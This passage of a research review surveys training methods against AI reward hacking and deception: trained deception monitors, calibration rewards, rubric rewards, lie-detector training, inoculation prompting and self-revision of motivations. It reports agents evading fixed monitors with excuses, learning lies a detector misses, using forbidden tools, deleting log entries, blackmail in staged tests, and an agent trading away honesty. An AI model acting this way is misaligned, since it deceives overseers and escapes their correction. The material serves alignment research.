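The score is +c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −c for anything else. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, Li and colleagues count negative scores as zero when calculating the agent's penalty, so the agent gains nothing from an incorrect accusation.

Li's method trains the monitor as well as the agent, because agents learn to get around a fixed monitor. In role-playing tasks with a fixed monitor, deception at first declined and then rose sharply. One agent, which recommended expensive brands to earn secret commissions, learned to justify this by saying that those brands were of higher quality. Once such an excuse got past the monitor, reward reinforced it. In Li's method, the monitor learns faster than the agent, so it can adapt to new excuses before they spread.

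Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a penalty that outweighs whatever the agent gains from deceptive inflation, an agent and a monitor that each respond as well as possible will settle on honest behaviour and accurate reports. The proof assumes that some honest policy is also truly the best one. The verifier may make mistakes. If a correct report should score at least c more than an incorrect one, the result still holds as long as the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than c/2, because two errors of that size can't reverse the order of the scores.

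The monitor has to name the behaviour, quote evidence from the run and explain how it supports the accusation, so that the verifier makes few errors. A simple text search then checks that the quotations are real. When Li's team removed this search, the verifier accepted about half of the unsupported reports, and the agent misbehaved in almost every run.

They tested the method on three small models. In the role-playing tasks, agents had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive. In the search tasks, a forbidden tool provided the correct answers, and in the shopping tasks, two restricted tools made the work easier. The table compares the trained monitor's result with the best result from the other methods or the original model. For search and shopping, it counts only successes achieved without these tools.

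| Model | Deception in role-playing | Success in search | Success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% → 6.3% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% → 9.4% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 15.6% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% → 7.2% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, agents used the forbidden search tool in nearly every run, but with the trained monitor they almost never did. The monitor's advantage over the best alternative was much smaller for the largest model, especially on the shopping task. Use of a forbidden tool is also easy to find in a record, so violations in these two tasks are easier to catch than most real deception.

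The method still worked when a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, monitored Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues take this as a promising sign for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. However, the verifier in that test was Qwen3-8B, so part of the supervision came from a model as capable as the agent.

The penalty needed also depends on how reliable the verifier is. Li and colleagues say that if task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 cancels the gain from deception, but this holds only if the verifier confirms every deception. Gemma-3-4B, used as the verifier, rejected 24% of valid accusations. At that rate, λ would have to be above 1/0.76, or about 1.32, even if the monitor caught every deception.

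The monitor corrects an evaluator who doesn't know what the agent did. When an agent openly clears a cache and sincerely says that this repaired the program, the monitor has no hidden action to report. It could point out an outage that appears in the run, but if the run shows no sign of one, the monitor may well share the agent's belief.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Even when a grader knows the right answer, the reward can encourage a learner to claim more than it knows. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher average score even when the chance of being right is 1%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of reward encourages overconfident guessing, which can increase hallucination.

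*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction, so they also apply it to models that reason or search.

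Damani's team asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and scores the confidence with the Brier score. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier reward is −(q − a)². When the true chance of success is p, its average is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The expected score is highest when the model's reported chance of success, q, equals its true chance, p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For example, when p is 0.6, the model scores −0.24 on average if it reports 0.6 and −0.40 if it claims to be certain of success.

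The Brier reward alone would make deliberate failure attractive, because a model can give an answer it knows is wrong, report a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore add it to the usual reward for a correct answer:

| What the model does | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and claims certainty | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
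| Gives its best answer and reports 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, the average sum is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules don't have this effect. With a logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalties, giving the best answer with honest confidence would earn about −0.07 in this example, less than the model would earn by failing deliberately.

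Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions. The model's accuracy was 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the combined reward. But the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, measured across ten bands of confidence, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the combined reward.

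On six other sets of questions, this gap was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. The combined reward thus improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but the model was still far from calibrated on them.

A small gap between a model's average confidence and its overall success rate isn't enough. If the model answers half of the questions with a 90% success rate and the other half with a 30% success rate, always reporting 60% leaves no gap, but that confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The Brier reward favours reporting 90% and 30% for the respective halves, which earns −0.15 on average, over always reporting 60%, which earns −0.24.

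*SanSi* (2026) rewards a model for choosing between listed options and subtracts the probability the model gave its choice from the reward. On average, training with this reward improves the Brier score. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than with ordinary supervised training in all three repetitions (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), while accuracy was about the same. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning.

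*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some newer rewards are not proper scoring rules. One of them penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. In a simpler version without the smoothing, if an answer had a 0.6 probability of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 confidence but only 0.40 for claiming certainty, so the reward would favour overconfidence.

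All these rewards count an answer as correct if it matches an answer key. Suppose an agent is asked why a test failed, and the key was written by a designer who blames caches. The agent is 95% sure that the server was down, but has learned that the key's answer is "the cache" in 90% of cases like this. Answering "the cache" with a confidence of 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.9² = 0.81, while answering "the server" with a confidence of 0.95 gets about −0.71. The reward therefore trains the agent to predict the key's answer and to report the probability that the key will match, even when the key is wrong. Damani's team marked answers in the main experiment by exact match with the key, so even a right answer in different words counted as wrong.

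Calibration also applies only to the claim that the grader scores. If the agent predicts whether the test will pass after it clears the cache, it may correctly say 90% and still be wrong about why the test would pass.

### Whose false belief each design corrects

The table compares the designs using the cache case, in which the reviewer approves the agent's report that clearing the cache solved the problem. The agent has either deleted the log entry about the outage, or never learned of the outage and believes its own report. For the last design, the reviewer's approval counts as success.

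| Design | If the agent hid the outage | If the agent believes its report |
|---|---|---|
| Real consequences | The test fails again in the next outage, and the reviewer can lower the rating | The same |
| Consequences simulated by the agent's own model | The simulation can include another outage | The simulation probably shows a lasting repair |
| Model of the reviewer's beliefs | The designer credits the approval to a real repair and not to this run | This works only if the designer can tell that the cache was fine |
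| Trained monitor | The monitor cites the deleted entry | The monitor finds no deception |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | The agent correctly predicts approval | The agent correctly predicts approval |

Belief models and monitors mainly address the evaluator's false beliefs about what the learner did. Hindsight addresses the evaluator's false beliefs about what will follow, and also the learner's if the consequences are real. Rewarding calibrated confidence addresses the learner's false beliefs about how likely it is to succeed.

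A false belief held by the reward's designer is harder to correct. If the designer awards a point for every cleared cache, a calibrated agent will correctly predict its points, and a monitor will confirm that it cleared the caches openly. Real consequences could reveal the designer's mistake, but only if someone checks whether the programs work instead of counting cleared caches.

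## Training designs that act on the reasons behind behaviour

Even a closely monitored agent that accurately predicts its own success can clear the cache for a bad reason. Some training designs therefore try to influence why the agent acts. They score its written reasoning, read its internal states, change the instructions under which training reinforces an act, or teach the agent reasons directly. A more speculative design lets the agent revise its own motivations.

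### Rewarding sound reasoning

A rubric lists what a good solution to a particular problem should contain or avoid. A judge, usually another language model, checks the learner's written reasoning against it. For the failing test, a rubric might add points for comparing the cache's age with the code's, and deduct points for treating one successful rerun as proof that the cache caused the failure.

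*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its judge that reasoning can deserve a low score even if the answer is right. The judge rates the reasoning on its understanding of the problem, choice of strategy, connections between steps, calculations and support for the answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rubrics that include recommended steps and common mistakes, and has a model check that each item is correct. As training went on, Qwen3-8B followed more of the recommended steps and made fewer of the listed mistakes.

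Mang and colleagues, who had sorted the flaws in a small model's correct answers, also tried to remove them with a rubric reward. They measured the share of competition problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. That share was 26.7% after training on answers alone and 62.6% with the rubric reward, and "miracle steps" fell by 71%. With so many attempts, a problem can count as solved even if the model rarely reasons soundly on it. A model that gives a sound, correct solution once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024.

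The earlier example with three routes to an answer shows why a rubric helps. When reward depended only on the answer, the first round of training gave the false route a push of +0.040. Suppose a judge using the rubric accepts 90% of right answers with sound reasoning and 10% of right answers without it, and only accepted answers earn reward. The sound route then earns 0.72 on average, the false route 0.06 and the other reasoning 0.02. Because the false route now earns less than the average of 0.18 over all attempts, its push becomes −0.060.

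However, if the judge finds the false reasoning convincing and accepts it 90% of the time, the false route earns 0.54 against an average of 0.42, and its push is +0.060. This judge strengthens the mistake more than a grader that ignores the reasoning does. A rubric written by a designer who blames caches could do the same.

A rubric reward is based on what the model writes, but Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning sometimes has little influence on the answer. A model that has memorised an answer could therefore learn to write a valid derivation that it doesn't use to reach that answer.

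Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write what its grader rewards while basing its decisions on something else. OpenAI considers it a mistake to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but reported that this happened in some training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

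### Why Byrnes distrusts rewards for outward behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a reward should depend on more than what a learner visibly does. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, which covers almost every reward in current use. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying applies only to lies that get caught. Training rewards a learner inconsistently for always following the rules, but consistently for following them except when nobody will notice. Byrnes expects a capable learner to end up with the second motivation and eventually to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm.

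In the earlier example, a false claim of success gained an agent 1 unit of reward if nobody checked it, and checking 25% of reports was enough to make honesty more rewarding. But if the agent can tell which reports people will check, it can lie only in the others and average 0.75 per task. More checking therefore removes the reward for lying indiscriminately, but the agent can still gain reward by recognising checks.

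Byrnes answers eight objections. The first is that an AI caught and punished for sneaky behaviour will learn to dislike it, especially if developers set honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave). He replies that a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot opens the gates. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone concludes only that this one was bad, not that all scones are. He argues that an AI caught in a honeypot would likewise learn which opportunities are traps.

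The prison analogy assumes part of what Byrnes needs to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, but an AI in training may not have a comparable desire. Byrnes can answer that rewards for undetected violations will have created one. That answer is convincing if such violations are common early in training, when habits form, but less so if the AI starts with a strong tendency to follow rules and seldom tries breaking them.

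Some other objections concern the reward. One could train a reward model on many labelled examples, but Byrnes expects that an AI that can fool people would also fool a model of their judgements. Christiano has suggested a reward function that becomes smarter along with the learner. Byrnes grants that AI assistants could catch much more misbehaviour, but they would miss some, so the learner would still be motivated to avoid being caught.

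Other proposals concern the learner. Training might favour simplicity, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so the AI might learn the rule without the exception. Byrnes replies that a learner can easily learn exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. One could also keep the AI from looking far ahead by rewarding each step according to an overseer's approval of it. Another option is to keep the AI too limited to devise sneaky plans. Byrnes doubts that such an AI could do the work people want from it.

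The last two objections are that models trained on human feedback don't try to launch coups, and that companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models cheating. Byrnes attributes the lack of coup attempts to the weakness of that training, since most of a language model's abilities come from pretraining. He also notes that models trained on automatically checked tasks have often lied and cheated. He thinks companies will fix the cheating they can see, but his worry is cheating they don't notice.

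His argument mainly concerns future systems that learn as the brain does. It applies to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that an algorithm won't necessarily find every strategy that would earn more reward, so the argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards hidden misbehaviour but doesn't establish how much of it a particular training run will produce.

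### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Human social instincts are Byrnes's main example of a reward that isn't behaviorist. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines a powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He thinks people get reward signals, even when they act in secret, from what they believe about others, including those far away, and from imagining how their friends would see them.

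Fear of spiders is a simpler case. The brain can detect a big spider in view, but it can't directly detect one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the visible spider triggered a negative signal, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward system generalises from seeing the spider to thinking about it, so that the thought triggers a signal too.

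A reward that responds to beliefs also responds to false ones. A man who wrongly believes that his friend is suffering feels the same distress as if it were true. If designers rewarded the coding agent whenever its internal activity represented the program as repaired, it would also get the reward when it cleared a good cache and wrongly believed that this had fixed the program. It might even learn to form that belief more easily. Such a reward could shape whether an agent cares about its users, but something else would have to keep its beliefs accurate. Byrnes says that he hasn't explained in detail how such rewards avoid the problem he describes.

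### Training with a lie detector

Researchers can already read some internal states of language models. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade detection. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer tells the company's finance chief, who asks whether anything unusual has happened, that nothing has.

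Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was a probe that read a model's activity at the end of an answer. They trained it on 5% of the data, where the true labels were known, and used it to help label the rest. They gave truthful answers a reward of 1, detected lies −1, and undetected lies 2. Undetected lies got the highest reward because Cundy and Gleave assumed that unsuspecting raters would prefer them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated choices based on these rewards.

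If the detector catches a lie with probability t, lying without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Indiscriminate lying earns more than 1 only when t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one-third. At t = 0.7, it would earn −0.1. Yet models trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, lied in over 85% of their answers even when the detector had caught up to about 70% of the lies in the original data. They did better than indiscriminate lying would have because they had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

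Three conditions mattered:

- **Accuracy.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, GRPO produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, the model lied in 93%.
- **Exploration.** GRPO lets a model try many answers and reinforces those that score well. Direct preference optimisation learns only from fixed pairs of answers, so it gives a model little chance to discover what fools the detector. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of accuracy.
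- **Distance from the original model.** Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, which was fairly honest here. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a large penalty brought lying close to zero, and with a very small one about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

With the smallest penalty, every answer followed the same template, which began with a note about responding cautiously and went on to vague "initial reports". Many lies from a model trained against the weaker detector evaded it by scoring below its threshold, but they still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

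The detector read the original model's activity as that model processed the answer, not the activity of the model in training. The model in training could therefore evade the detector only by changing its words. If the reward were based on that model's own activity, training could also change how it represents a lie. This experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

The result also doesn't show why the honest models were honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that undetected lying remained the best-rewarded policy throughout. Accurate detection and limited exploration kept the models from finding it. That is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the models came to care about truth. A lie detector, like a monitor, also can't correct a sincere mistake.

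### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A designer can also keep the reward the same and change what the rewarded behaviour suggests about the model. A model that cheats when asked to is following an instruction, whereas cheating unasked suggests a dishonest character. Inoculation prompting uses this difference. During training, developers prompt the model with an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and they remove that instruction when people use the model.

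Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) each published the method under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan's team suggests that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training needs to change the model less and the change spreads less to other situations.

To see how this could work, suppose a model cheats with probability

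p = 1/(1 + e^−(g + h))

where g is its general tendency to cheat and h is the effect of the instruction, which is 0 when there is no instruction. Training on one example of cheating moves g by 1 − p times the learning rate, here set to 1.

| Training prompt | Probability of cheating before the update | Change in g | Later probability without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | +0.90 | 21.5% |
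| Asks for cheating | 95% | +0.05 | 10.5% |

Because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training hardly changes the model's general tendency to cheat. An instruction that the model mostly ignores would therefore offer little protection, and the evidence broadly fits this. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour at all, perhaps because the original model refuses.

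Wichers and colleagues trained models on fixed examples that were partly good and partly bad. One model, Qwen-2-7B, was trained only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it nevertheless wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it still learned to write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse.

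In another test, they trained Gemma 2B to praise users and confirm their solutions to arithmetic problems. The users in the training data were always right, but the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct mostly reduced this, while telling it to praise the user mostly didn't. The first instruction gives the model a true belief that justifies agreeing, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn agreement for its own sake. But the method is sensitive to wording. An instruction to "behave" as if the solution was correct worked far better than one to "respond" as if it was.

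Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the bad behaviour in unrelated conversations almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact. The model's beliefs about the instruction therefore seem to matter, not only the presence of extra words.

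### Changing the prompt after the model has acted

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and a prompt that asks for cheating will produce more cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models that exploited a loophole in nearly all training runs under such a prompt, but almost never did so after the prompt was removed.

Recontextualization avoids asking for bad behaviour while the model acts. The model answers an ordinary prompt x, and the update then treats its answer y as a response to a changed prompt x′ that permits the behaviour:

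α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x′)

Wichers and colleagues proposed this version for future work. It reverses the experiment with perfect labels, where researchers encouraged cheating only while the model produced its solutions. That experiment strengthened thoughts about cheating under ordinary prompts. Recontextualization instead ties what the model learns to a prompt that nobody will use later.

According to Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training works against a motivation to follow instructions if breaking them earns more reward than following them. Developers can preserve the motivation by repairing the reward or by changing the instructions to match what it rewards. Inoculation prompting takes the second approach. Anthropic has used it in training its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation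 Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites Wong and others (2026), who found that it gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

### When the suppressed behaviour returns

A model that keeps its motivation to follow instructions should misbehave when asked to and behave well otherwise. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models often don't behave this way. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about an evil assistant. The model seemed well behaved under ordinary tests, but it gave misaligned answers when the prompt called it a truthful assistant or a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code didn't give misaligned answers to these prompts.

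In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format. The researchers then inoculated ten copies by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, most copies gave the name in at most 1% of answers, though the inoculation failed in one. With the instruction restored, they gave the name almost every time. They also gave it in many answers when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

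The last result is hard to explain if the model was only following instructions. It suggests that training tied the behaviour to prompts that look like the inoculation prompt, whatever they ask for. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this reading. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and this closeness predicted their effect better than similarity of text did. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites Riché and Warncke (2026), who attribute part of inoculation's benefit to training with a fixed prompt, whatever it says. That would explain why removing the prompt removes the behaviour even if the model doesn't conclude that the behaviour was permitted. It can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions did much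 worse in Wichers's tests.

The wording of the inoculation prompt made a large difference here too. A different prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in every copy, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Training a model on answers it had written itself, as reinforcement learning does, also helped. After GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the model had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. When the model had written them, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way from training on its own answers.

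These experiments were small and used supervised training, so they don't measure the risk in commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation useful because it often removes the misbehaviour from ordinary use. But it mostly changes when the misbehaviour appears, so a developer who tests only ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the model's character has changed.

Later variants try to limit which prompts can bring out the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that may contain bad behaviour and pairs clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. In every test on harmful advice, this produced less broad misalignment than standard inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes another approach, which sends what the model learns from suspect examples into separate parameters that the developers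 delete before release. If all of the unwanted learning goes there, no prompt can bring it back. But this approach requires someone to identify the suspect examples first.

The same method could in principle apply to the coding agent. A training prompt might ask it to clear the cache after every failure, whatever the cause. Rewarding the agent for clearing the cache would then give it less reason to conclude that caches cause failures. However, the designer would have to suspect the mistake beforehand. If the agent's output still blamed the cache, training would also reinforce that statement.

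### Teaching the reasons

A model can learn different reasons for good behaviour from the same examples of it. Anthropic demonstrated this by training two copies of a model on documents about the principles behind its intended behaviour, which included preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by the value of affordable products, and the second copy's by support for American products. Anthropic then trained both copies on the same examples of preferred cheeses. The first copy generalised to preferring affordable products, and the second to preferring American ones.

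Anthropic calls this extra stage model spec midtraining, because the documents discuss a specification of how the model should behave. It uses the same technique that implanted the beliefs about graders, but these documents describe values the developer wants the model to have.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, also teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and others (2025) in which this kind of training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A reward-seeker can treat a principle as information about what graders like, and reason from it fluently without caring about it.

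Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) compares several ways to stop the company's models from resorting to blackmail in a staged scenario. Training on prompts very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but didn't improve results on a separate automated alignment assessment. Anthropic warns that such training is risky because it hides misalignment from one test without reducing it much elsewhere. Training on documents about the model's principles and stories about AIs that behave admirably did improve results on the separate assessment, although they looked nothing like the tests. So did training on conversations in which the model advised a user with an ethical dilemma.

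Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short summary of this work, reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, or to 3% when ethical deliberation was added to the same responses. It also reports that 3 million tokens of difficult advice conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test.

This is the best evidence among these designs that the reasons in the training data affect what a model does in unfamiliar situations. But it comes from a developer's tests of its own models, and the added deliberation also gave the model more text to learn from. The cheese experiment controls for this better, because both copies received documents and identical examples. Both experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a model adopted the value or learned that it is the kind of assistant that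 acts this way. These two possibilities would lead to different behaviour if someone convinced the model that it was a different kind of assistant.

Teaching reasons also makes behaviour depend on whether the reasons are true. A model that prefers a cheese because it is affordable should lose that preference when the price triples, which is an advantage over a preference taught without a reason. But honesty taught through a false claim, such as that somebody checks every report, can fail when the model learns that the claim is false. A true reason, such as the harm that false reports do to the people who rely on them, doesn't have this weakness. Reward may still override even a good reason, as it overrode written principles in Howe and Carroll's experiments.

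### Letting the learner revise its own motivations

A designer could go further and let the learner change its motivations when it finds fault with them. After some months, the coding agent might review its habits, learn from the server's log that caches never caused the failures, and ask for training that removes the habit of clearing them. It could do this even if it had come to value clearing caches for its own sake and every test was still passing.

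By reflecting, a learner can find mistakes that its rewards would not reveal and its designers did not think to look for. Evidentialism describes people as revising their desires in this way, and Railton's account of a person's good gives authority to what that person would want if informed. The learner may also be the only one who knows that one of its habits once depended on a belief the learner has given up.

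People already change their own motivations indirectly. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. In his terms, their learned values reject alcohol while their reward system still favours it, so they alter the reward system to match. Most of us would approve, but a programmer whose agent did the same would see a problem, because the reward they wrote would no longer determine what the agent learns to want. If the agent edits its reward before anyone can react, penalising it afterwards is too late.

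Whether a revision to an agent's values is an improvement depends on the motivations that guide it. Suppose an agent values each working program at 10 and each honest report at 2, and writes one report per program. It expects to finish 60 of its next 100 programs if it stays honest, and 85 if it gives up honesty, because reviewers will interrupt it less. By its present values, staying honest is worth 800 (600 for the programs and 200 for the reports), and giving up honesty is worth 850. It would therefore give up its concern for honesty without any false belief or error of reasoning. If training had set the value of an honest report at 3, staying honest would have been worth 900, and the agent would have kept that concern.

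The designer may have wanted honesty to limit how the agent pursues working programs, not to be traded off against them. Byrnes sketches an agent that judges every plan by its results and by how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The second standard covers the whole course of the plan, so it counts against taking control away from people now and returning it later, which a standard based only on the final outcome would allow. The second standard would also count against the agent revising itself in any way that people couldn't inspect or undo.

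The proposal has weaknesses too. If the agent combines the two judgements in a weighted average, as Byrnes suggests it might, a large enough gain in results can outweigh the loss of control. The agent's concept of human control may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

A more cautious design would let the agent drop a means as soon as it learned that the means didn't work, but require it to propose any change in its final motivations to its developers. The agent that clears caches as a means to working programs could then stop as soon as it learned that the caches were fine. If clearing caches had become an end in itself, the developers would decide whether to change that motivation. They would need to know that the caches were fine, and an agent that wanted to keep the habit would have a reason not to tell them.
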